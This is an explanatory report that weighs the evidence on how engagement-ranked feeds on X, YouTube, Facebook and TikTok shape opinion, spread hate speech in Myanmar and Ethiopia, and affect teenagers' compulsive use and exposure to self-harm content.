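| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. The size of the shifts is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 10.2 points for the question about Trump. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off produced no clear movement, although that comparison had three times as many participants and should have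 detected a smaller effect.

Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people supported, which agrees with the Meta trials. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such loyalties are too settled to move in seven weeks, unlike opinions about a current investigation or a foreign leader. Those opinions seem to have shifted among Republicans and independents and stayed largely unchanged among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

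### Why switching it off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Someone trying the algorithmic feed for the first time may see several posts by a conservative activist and follow the account. If they later return to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will still appear there. Someone who has used the algorithm for years has probably built up many such follows, so turning it off leaves much of its influence in place.

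The researchers tested this by collecting lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched to the algorithmic feed followed more conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, than those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off made no clear difference to the kinds of accounts people followed. In a smaller group who ran a browser extension at the end of the study, switching the algorithm on raised the share of posts by conservative accounts in people's *chronological* feeds by 9 percentage points, or 60%.

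This is good evidence that the algorithm changes whom people follow, but weaker evidence that the new follows caused the change in opinions. Throughout the seven weeks, people saw posts the algorithm chose, and these may have influenced them directly.

People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users, and in this sample they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. Randomly assigning feeds to new users when they join would be a cleaner test, but only the company could do it.

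The same explanation might account for the lack of effects in the Meta trials, whose participants had already used the algorithm. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by switching the algorithm on for people who use Facebook without it.

### Engagement or the owner's preferences?

The extension also recorded what each feed contained. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm favoured posts that got more engagement. The two feeds also differed in their political mix.

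| Share of posts | Chronological | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |

Participants still saw about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones in both feeds. The algorithm gave conservative posts a larger boost relative to their starting share, and it cut posts from news organisations by more than half.

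Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the shift in opinions may be a by-product of ranking for attention. On this view, conservative posts happened to be more engaging on X in 2023, and an algorithm with the same goal could favour the left elsewhere. His argument is supported by an earlier study, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

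Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects also depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. Some ranking rules, such as Twitter's 2023 boost for paying subscribers' posts, don't depend on predicted engagement. If subscribers leaned to the right, that rule alone would have made the feed more conservative. The fall in posts from news organisations could be due to engagement ranking, if such posts attract few replies, or to a choice by X to rank them lower.

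The experiment cannot separate these causes because it switched the whole feed on or off at once. It therefore shows that X's algorithm in 2023 affected opinions, but not whether engagement optimisation caused the effect. X has changed its ranking several times since, so the size and even the direction of the effect may differ today.

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* uses a method that could help to separate the effect of engagement from other causes of a skew. Its researchers ran automated accounts and found that TikTok's recommendations leaned Republican. They then built models to predict what the accounts would have seen if views, likes, comments, shares and channel popularity had determined the recommendations. Any lean beyond that prediction must have another cause, but it could still be a form of engagement that outsiders can't see, such as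 how long people watch each video.

### Did YouTube radicalise its viewers?

A rabbit hole is a run of increasingly similar recommendations on one theme, set off by a user's attention to it. The best-known claim about rabbit holes is that YouTube led ordinary viewers towards extremism. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made this claim in 2018, when she said YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* recounts her report that the site suggested white supremacists and Holocaust deniers after videos of Donald Trump, and left-wing conspiracy theories after videos of Bernie Sanders. Her explanation, that more extreme videos keep people watching, was plausible because YouTube trained its recommender to increase viewing time.

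Early research seemed to support the idea that engagement-ranked feeds change what people see and believe. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* describes how Ribeiro and others tracked people's comments over several years and found many moving from right-wing contrarian channels to far-right ones. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found that six of seven studies of extremist videos implicated the recommender.

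But finding extreme videos near moderate ones, or viewers who move from one to the other, does not show that recommendations caused the movement. Munger and Phillips objected that such research treated radicalisation like a zombie bite, as if exposure were enough to convert people. They argued that YouTube served an audience that already wanted these ideas. Milli and colleagues note that later studies found people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions or links on other sites.

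**Following the recommendations.** For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues created 100,000 automated accounts. Each account watched 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum, then followed up to twenty successive "up next" recommendations. They scored each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), based on the political figures followed by the Twitter users who shared it.

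The average score of the congenial videos along the trail rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing accounts and went from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing. These shifts are much smaller than originally claimed. However, channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic became more common further along the trail. They never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations, but about a third of all accounts, and 40% of the most right-wing ones, encountered at least one. Small percentages add up over many recommendations. Someone who sees twenty, each with a 2% chance of coming from such a channel, has a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one.

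**Comparing recommendations with real viewers' choices.** Accounts that follow every recommendation can't show what a person would have watched otherwise. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) therefore used the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation.

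The accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the home page.

The two studies are compatible because YouTube can recommend a few problematic channels to right-wing viewers and still recommend fewer partisan videos than those viewers would choose for themselves. Together, the studies make it unlikely that the recommender pushed large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremism in the early 2020s.

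Neither study can show what happened when Tufekci made her claim, because YouTube made major changes to its recommender in 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that their conclusion covers the period since those changes. Their method also treats everything a person watched beyond what the simple rules would have selected as that person's preference. If YouTube offers twenty videos and a viewer picks the most extreme one, the method attributes the choice to the viewer, even though the viewer might never have found the video without the recommendation. The tastes that the accounts copied may also have developed over years of recommendations.

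There is less research on whether the recommendations change opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, researchers built a video site from real YouTube recommendations. After each video, participants chose the next from four options. In one version, three of the four shared the political slant of the last video, and in the other, the options were evenly balanced. The difference had limited effects on polarisation. But participants watched at most five videos in a single session, so the experiment offers little evidence about the effects of watching for an hour every night.

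### Effects that these trials cannot measure

All the experiments on opinions changed some people's feeds and left everyone else's alone, so they can measure only how a person's feed affects that person. Like companies' own A/B tests, they miss how creators adapt to the ranking, because both groups see posts by the same creators.

Suppose that without engagement ranking, 10% of political posts would be hostile. Once creators learn that hostility gets replies, the share rises to 15%. The algorithm then favours the more provocative posts, so 18% of the political posts its users see are hostile. A trial that gives some people a chronological feed will find a difference of three percentage points, from 15% to 18%. The full effect of the ranking is eight points, but the trial misses five of them because the rise from 10% to 15% affects both feeds.

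These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The hidden part could be smaller than the visible part or have the opposite sign, for instance if the ranking encourages some publishers to produce better work. Milli and colleagues point out that the same problem affects their audit, because the chronological posts came from people writing for an engagement-ranked service.

Opinions also spread outside the feed. A participant with a chronological feed still talks to friends and relatives whose feeds haven't changed. Politicians and journalists use X heavily, and the philosopher Belén Laspra notes in Science Media Centre Spain's collection of reactions that they carry arguments from X into newspapers and broadcasts. The algorithm could influence even people who never open the app. In a trial, this influence would affect both groups equally, so comparing them would not reveal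 it.

Paying people to leave a service removes more of its influence, but doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which leaving Facebook for a month in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Excluding a survey question about what news participants remembered seeing roughly halves that effect, which could then be due to chance. The experiment also found no clear change in affective polarisation. Participants still lived among people who used Facebook, so the experiment didn't remove all of its influence.

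To measure the total effect, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities, including the people who write the posts, and follow them for years. Companies sometimes make such changes across entire countries, but they rarely choose the countries at random, so researchers can't easily separate the effects of the ranking from those of elections, news events and other changes in the same period.

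## What happened when Facebook ranked posts by the interaction they provoked?

In January 2018, Facebook began to rank posts by how much "meaningful social interaction" (MSI) they were likely to produce. The change affected users in many countries at the same time, so researchers had no unaffected country to compare them with. But Facebook's staff studied the results for years, and in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked a large collection of their memos. The leak also included Instagram's research on teenagers, which the next section covers.

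Most of what the public knows about the change comes from newspaper reports on those memos. The reports are good evidence of what staff found and proposed, but weaker evidence of how common each problem was, because journalists chose which memos to describe.

### Why Facebook changed the feed

Mark Zuckerberg told his product teams to focus on helping people interact with friends and family rather than find relevant content, according to Fortune (2018). He said research had found that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook and presented this as a sacrifice.

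The company also had a commercial reason. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported for *The Wall Street Journal* that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Managers feared that users might eventually leave. Staff never fully explained the decline, but suspected that professionally made video was crowding out posts by ordinary people.

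The two motives were compatible, since a feed that people found more worthwhile might also keep them on Facebook. The company was still optimising for engagement, but it had accepted less viewing time in exchange for more comments, reactions and reshares.

### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook measured the success of the new ranking with a points system. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

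Suppose that Facebook expects the following responses if it shows each of two posts to 1,000 people. Ignoring the multipliers, the posts score:

- Wedding photograph, with 100 likes and 2 significant comments: 100 + 2 × 30 = 160
- Attack on a politician, with 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 10 significant comments: 20 + 10 × 5 + 10 × 30 = 370

The attack scores more than twice as high as the photograph, with a fifth as many likes. Most of its points come from comments, which count equally whether they support the attack or object to it. If angry reactions scored zero, the attack would still score 320. Facebook would also have to cut the value of a comment below 10 points to rank the photograph first.

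In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, sent Facebook the example of a BuzzFeed post entitled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments criticised BuzzFeed for publishing the post or argued about race. If all 16,000 comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes.

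### What publishers and parties told the company

The change partly worked. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of people using the service each day mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

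Peretti complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had its own reason to object, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, but political parties in several countries described the same pressure. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they tried not to make them, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

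These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that campaigns negatively may want to blame an algorithm. Outside figures are inconclusive. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but it measured the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, and those clashes could explain the rise without any change in ranking. Still, the parties were admitting to conduct that reflected badly on them, and their accounts match the incentives the formula created.

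If they are right, the change affected what people wrote as well as which posts Facebook showed, and experiments on individual users' feeds would miss much of that effect.

### The angry reaction

In 2017, before the MSI change, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), an investigation for *The Washington Post*. Staff reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than pressing like and so suggests a stronger response. One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

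In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and anti-vaccine content. Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to press "angry" to signal dislike, but doing so caused Facebook to show more posts of that kind.

| When | Value of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
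| 2020 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 |

Facebook could have made the cuts sooner, as staff began circulating a proposal in July 2019 to cut the value of several reactions to that of one like or to zero. A later version would have kept "love" and "sad" worth four likes because they appeared less often on harmful posts. At the last minute, managers stopped the plan to apply these measures worldwide because they were reluctant to value some emotions more than others. Staff disagreed about this, and some pointed out that anger is a basic human emotion and that posts which provoke it may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. The proposal returned later that year and failed again.

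After Facebook cut the value of an angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity stayed the same. The company made other adjustments around the same time, such as no longer counting single-character comments, so this change may not account for all of the improvement.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the *Post*'s emphasis on anger. All the reactions had carried the same weight, and people used "love" far more. A Facebook document from 2020 listed 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions a week. At five points each, loves across the whole site would have earned about 55 billion points and angry reactions about 2 billion. The balance could be very different within politics and news, because angry reactions were concentrated on particular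 kinds of post.

Very high scores also weakened Facebook's attempts to limit harmful posts. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that a few reached a billion. When the system classified such a post as harmful and halved its score, the post still had 500 million points and stayed at the top of people's feeds.

### The reshares Zuckerberg kept

Other staff focused on reshares. Internal researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which are posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author.

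Staff later focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI". It raised a post in someone's feed if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A user who was unlikely to comment on a political rumour could still see it near the top of their feed if the system predicted that their friends would argue about it once the user passed it on.

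In early tests, reducing this component also reduced the spread of false content. Facebook adopted the reduction for political and health information in spring 2020, and was already making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She reported in April 2020 that he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had adopted MSI as a proxy for users' well-being, but was now using it as a reason to refuse a change that would probably have made the feed more accurate.

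In August 2021, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of engagement measures now outweighed the benefits.

Backstrom also said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce such abuse. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, arguing that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The history of American polarisation supports him, but Facebook's staff had reached a narrower conclusion in the memos, that the formula rewarded angrier and less accurate posts. The randomised trial described in the previous section fits both positions, because removing reshares cut the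 amount of untrustworthy news people saw without detectably changing polarisation.

### Myanmar

Critics have also accused Facebook of contributing to mass killing, an accusation that combines three charges. The **hosting** charge is that people used Facebook to publish incitement. The **weak moderation** charge is that the company failed to remove posts that broke its rules. The **algorithmic amplification** charge is that Facebook's ranking or recommendations showed the posts to more people than would otherwise have seen them.

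A single post can involve all three. Suppose 10,000 people see a call to violence that only 4,000 would have seen in a chronological feed. Amplification then accounts for 6,000 views. If prompt removal would have limited the post to 500 views, weak moderation accounts for 9,500, including most or all of the same 6,000. To establish amplification, investigators need to know both that the post stayed up and how people came to see it.

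In August 2017 Myanmar's army, the Tatmadaw, began a campaign of killing, rape and expulsion against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that there was enough evidence to investigate and prosecute senior officers for genocide. It named the army as the main perpetrator and blamed the authorities for encouraging a climate in which hate speech thrived.

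The mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in Myanmar, where it was the only internet most users knew. It criticised the company's response as slow and ineffective. It did not conclude that posts had caused the violence, but called for an independent and thorough examination of that question. It also regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in the country.

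There is ample evidence that Facebook hosted hate speech against the Rohingya. Amnesty International UK recounts that Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, the commander of Myanmar's army, wrote on his Facebook page in 2017 that the country "has no Rohingya race". In *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), United Nations investigators analysed the army's part in spreading hate speech, using material posted on 43 Facebook pages between July and December 2017.

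Facebook accepted much of the charge that its moderation was weak. It paid the non-profit consultancy BSR to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar and let BSR keep editorial control. BSR interviewed 60 people there, as well as Facebook employees, and concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to prevent people from using its service to incite violence. Facebook agreed with this conclusion in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018).

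Warofka's figures suggest how poor the moderation had been. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook's own systems found only 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before anyone reported it. By the third quarter of 2018, the figure was 63%. The company had also hired 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages. These percentages don't show how much hate speech Facebook missed altogether. Most of the remedies concerned moderation, but Facebook also planned to change its ranking to reduce the distribution of sensational posts.

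In *The social atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International argued that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified" incitement against the Rohingya and substantially increased the risk of mass violence. It also argued that better moderation alone would probably not have prevented the harm.

The worst violence came months before the MSI change, so that change cannot have caused it. Facebook raised the value of emoji reactions at some point in 2017, and the higher value may already have applied. The broader issue is engagement ranking, which Facebook had used for years.

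Amnesty gives an example from 2014, before the violence. Facebook supported a campaign against hate speech by creating stickers that users could post in reply to hateful posts, with messages such as "Think before you share". Activists soon noticed that the system treated the stickers as a sign that people liked the posts, and showed the posts to more users. This is the same mistake as counting an angry reaction as approval, but the account rests on the activists' observations, not on measurements of how far the posts spread.

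Amnesty's best figure is for a video of Wirathu, a Buddhist monk known for his hostility to Muslims. More than 70% of the video's views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had played another video, according to Fortune (2022). This is direct evidence of amplification, but the video apparently spread after Facebook banned Wirathu in 2018, so it is weak evidence about 2017.

Amnesty also quotes an internal Facebook document from August 2019. Its author blamed much of the spread of hate speech and misinformation on the company's "core product mechanics", including optimising for engagement. The author was describing Facebook's services worldwide and did not measure what happened in Myanmar.

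It is well established that Facebook hosted hateful posts in Myanmar and moderated them poorly. Given how its ranking worked, it probably amplified them too, but nobody has published a measurement of this for the months around the killings. The effect of any amplification on the violence is even harder to establish. Soldiers under a single command carried out most of the crimes, and they did not need recommended posts to prompt them to act. Hateful posts might have had more influence on the civilians and local militias who joined in, or on the wider public that tolerated the campaign.

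### Ethiopia

The case about Ethiopia concerns the war centred on its northern region of Tigray, from November 2020 to November 2022. By then Facebook had the MSI formula, and its own staff had warned it about the formula's effects.

In October 2021 Facebook users began posting attacks on Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University. They called him a snake and accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party whose forces were fighting the government. Some commenters urged others to act quickly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026).

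His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. According to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026), he says the posts included his father's photograph and home address, and that he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove them without success. His fellow petitioners are Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group. Tekle, who worked for Amnesty International, says false accusations on Facebook made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia.

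They accuse Meta of amplifying hateful material as well as moderating it weakly. Their petition, quoted by Mwananchi, claims that users learn to post such material because it gets them more visibility: "The darker the content, the higher the likelihood it will be prioritized." The Polish and Spanish parties told Facebook something similar, but about negative campaigning rather than incitement to kill.

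According to the Katiba Institute, the petitioners want Meta to stop promoting viral hate and to demote incitement, starting with the emergency measures it used after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* explains that they also want more moderators who know the necessary languages and a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims.

Meta has mainly disputed whether a Kenyan court may hear the case. It argued that it had no employees in Kenya, that the alleged harm happened elsewhere and that users had agreed to bring disputes in the United States. In April 2025 the High Court rejected its attempt to end the case. The judge held that the court had jurisdiction over the alleged violations, and that the disputed facts about Meta's links to Kenya, where a contractor had moderated Facebook posts, needed a trial. He sent the case to a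 bench of at least three judges, who must consider whether a company can be liable when its algorithms amplify harmful content, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025).

Nobody seriously disputes that Facebook hosted attacks on Meareg Amare. The evidence of weak moderation includes his son's unanswered requests, as well as complaints from Ethiopian members of Meta's "trusted partner" programme, which lets local groups report dangerous posts. One partner said Facebook staff had replied that they were not "arbiters of truth". Meta says it invests heavily in moderation and works with local experts. Gathimba argues that Facebook preferred mild measures to removing posts because it wanted to protect its MSI figures. If so, the pursuit of engagement weakened moderation as well as shaping the ranking.

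The leaked memos are less direct evidence of amplification than they seem. They show that the MSI formula could favour hostile posts, but Facebook had changed two of its most criticised parts before anyone posted about Professor Meareg Amare. Angry reactions had carried no weight in the formula since September 2020, and staff were reducing the weight on downstream reshares in Ethiopia by April 2020. The published accounts don't give the size of that reduction or show whether it was still in force in 2021. Comments could still raise a post's ranking, and the posts about the professor attracted many.

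There is no public count of how many people saw those posts because Facebook recommended them, and how many saw them because they followed the posters, searched for the posts or opened a shared link. The figure for Wirathu's video suggests that Facebook could work this out from its records. Even that count would not show how the killers learned the professor's address. They might have heard it from a friend who had seen it on Facebook, or from someone in the same town who had never used Facebook.

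Almost four years after the petitioners filed the case, the court has not decided whether their allegations are true. Meta opposes their request to add new evidence, and the court scheduled a hearing on the request for 12 November 2026.

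## Does engagement optimisation harm children and teenagers?

Critics make three charges against the feeds that teenagers use. They say the feeds cause compulsive use, in which users continue despite wanting to stop or cut down. They also say the feeds lead vulnerable users to harmful material, such as videos about self-harm. Their broadest charge is that the feeds have worsened young people's mental health overall.

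Each charge can be true without the others. One teenager may lose an hour's sleep every night to harmless football clips, while another spends only twenty minutes a day on an app but watches videos about suicide. Social media could also make teenagers unhappy for reasons unrelated to ranking, such as seeing photographs of parties they weren't invited to.

### Using an app for longer than intended

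The most careful measurement of compulsive use comes from an experiment on adults. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 Americans through Facebook and Instagram adverts in 2020 and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They define digital addiction as habit formation, in which using more today makes people want to use more tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

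To measure habit formation, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group spent 56 minutes a day less on the apps than the others, a 39% reduction. They still spent 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting a daily limit on each app. New limits took effect the next day, and most people could not override them immediately. The tool was optional, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. On average, the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants would have given up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that some were not content with their own choices.

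Allcott and colleagues then used a mathematical model to estimate that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less in the long run. This estimate is the source of the often-quoted figure that such problems cause 31% of social media use. It is larger than the measured 22 minutes because each day of lower use weakens the habit and so reduces use on later days. The 31% therefore depends on the model's assumptions about how habits build up and fade, as well as on the experiment.

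People also vary widely around this average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, according to *Digital addiction*, a summary for policymakers (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). People can also overuse an app and still be better off with it, since someone can regret the last half-hour on YouTube and still be glad that YouTube exists.

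The participants had an average age of 34, and none was under 18. Results were similar among those under 30. Allcott and colleagues suggest that teenagers may form habits more easily and be less aware of their own self-control problems. If so, the adult figures would be too low for them. But the method might not work well on teenagers, because it measures overuse against what people would choose in advance, and a 13-year-old may have no settled view of how much social media is good for them.

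Many young people say they want to use social media less. In a French poll of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25, reported in Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), more than eight in ten said they spent too much time on it. The poll recorded this stated preference but did not test whether they had tried to cut down and failed.

### Infinite scroll and autoplay

The 31% figure is not an estimate of how much use engagement optimisation causes, because the experiment changed people's incentives and gave them a tool but left the apps as they were. The experiment also included web browsers, which have no ranking model of their own, and people may stay on an app for messages from friends as well as for recommendations.

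Campaigners often blame infinite scroll, which loads more posts whenever the user reaches the bottom, and autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. Both remove a moment when someone might decide to stop, so they fit the two-system model described earlier. Allcott and colleagues discuss both features but don't test either directly, and call for more research to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones.

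They call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. Suppose switching off autoplay cuts viewing by 10 minutes a day. If most users, asked in the morning, want it off that evening, autoplay was exploiting a self-control problem. If most want it on, it was probably just convenient.

The word "addiction" is disputed. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), says the term may suit a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious damage to their lives, but not the vast majority of users, including children. She thinks calling ordinary use an addiction shifts attention from how apps are designed to diagnosing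 individuals, which makes it harder to hold platforms responsible for the children who are badly affected.

Her position is compatible with the experiment. Most participants used the apps somewhat more than they would have chosen to, which is a much milder problem than the one she describes.

### Test accounts on TikTok

TikTok infers interests from viewing alone, so researchers can test its recommender with accounts that only watch and skip videos. Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) describes a test with 40 automated accounts registered as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya. The researchers analysed 31 of them. Each account ran for about an hour a day for ten days, watched videos twice if their descriptions contained certain words or hashtags, and skipped the rest.

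Some accounts rewatched only videos about mental health. Reviewers examined 540 of the videos that TikTok recommended to a sample of these accounts. They classed 17% of the videos from the first hour as potentially harmful, and 44% of those from the tenth. For the American accounts that rewatched mental health videos, videos with mental health terms in their descriptions reached 40% to 55% of the feed between the fifth and eighth days.

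Other accounts rewatched videos on both mental health and general subjects such as pets and travel, with three times as many search terms for the general subjects. Mental health videos made up less than 1% of these accounts' feeds in the United States and at most 1.4% in Kenya. Mental health videos dominated the feed only when an account showed no other interest. That is probably rare among teenagers in general but may be less rare among those in a crisis.

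The reviewers' "potentially harmful" class also covers very different videos. Of the 147 videos in it, 68 showed people talking about their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Fifteen glamorised or trivialised such problems, and five mentioned plans for suicide or self-harm, explained how to do it or encouraged it. Amnesty International argues that even the milder videos may harm a depressed child who sees almost nothing else. That is plausible, but a test with automated accounts cannot measure this effect, and some viewers may find such videos comforting.

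In July and August 2025 Amnesty International repeated the exercise in France. A researcher manually ran three accounts, again registered as 13-year-olds, and rewatched anything related to sadness or mental health. Within 20 minutes nearly every video in all three feeds was about mental health. Two of the accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did within three hours.

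The researchers also copied between about 150 and 390 videos from the viewing history of one of these accounts onto new automated accounts. They then collected the next 201 recommendations for each new account without reacting to them, to avoid influencing the results. When sad videos that the original account had watched made up 4.9% of the history, almost 13% of the new recommendations were sad videos. When they made up 7.6% of the history, 16% of the new recommendations were sad videos.

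The algorithm's response was less extreme than it sounds, because the accounts had also skipped most videos on other subjects, which gave it a stronger signal than the 4.9% figure reflects. Watching videos about self-harm and suicide also led TikTok to recommend more of them, though the effect was weaker than for sad videos. The videos about sadness and self-harm had fewer views than the harmless ones, which suggests that TikTok recommended them because of how the accounts behaved and not because the videos were popular.

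These tests are good evidence that TikTok's recommender can fill a feed with depressing videos based only on what a user watches. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens to real children. The French automated test used only 12 accounts, and real children are unlikely to rewatch every video on one theme and skip nearly everything else. But real users also like, save and search for videos, which could make the effect stronger.

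TikTok says it breaks up clusters of videos on subjects such as sadness and hopelessness, but Amnesty International found no sign of this in the accounts run by hand. In November 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over such rabbit holes. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*).

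Interviews with teenagers suggest that they sometimes like a video for reasons other than wanting to see more of the same. Maëlle, an 18-year-old who had been drawn into videos about depression and self-harm, told Amnesty International that she liked such videos to encourage the people in them to get well. A recommender that treats likes as approval would show her more of them. Amnesty International found her and a few other young people through a group taking legal action against TikTok, so her experience may not be typical.

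### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a British girl, died in 2017, aged 14. At the inquest in September 2022, the senior coroner Andrew Walker concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". He found that this content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), a statement from the family's solicitors.

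In her last six months Molly viewed about 16,000 posts on Instagram. Roughly 13% of them, about 2,100 posts or nearly a dozen a day, concerned suicide, depression or self-harm. According to the NZ Herald, the coroner said that algorithms had in some circumstances produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which Molly had not asked for.

Meta's witness said the posts were "nuanced and complicated", and that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express themselves online. Removing such posts could isolate people who are asking for help, so this is a serious argument for allowing them, but a much weaker one for recommending them to a depressed 14-year-old.

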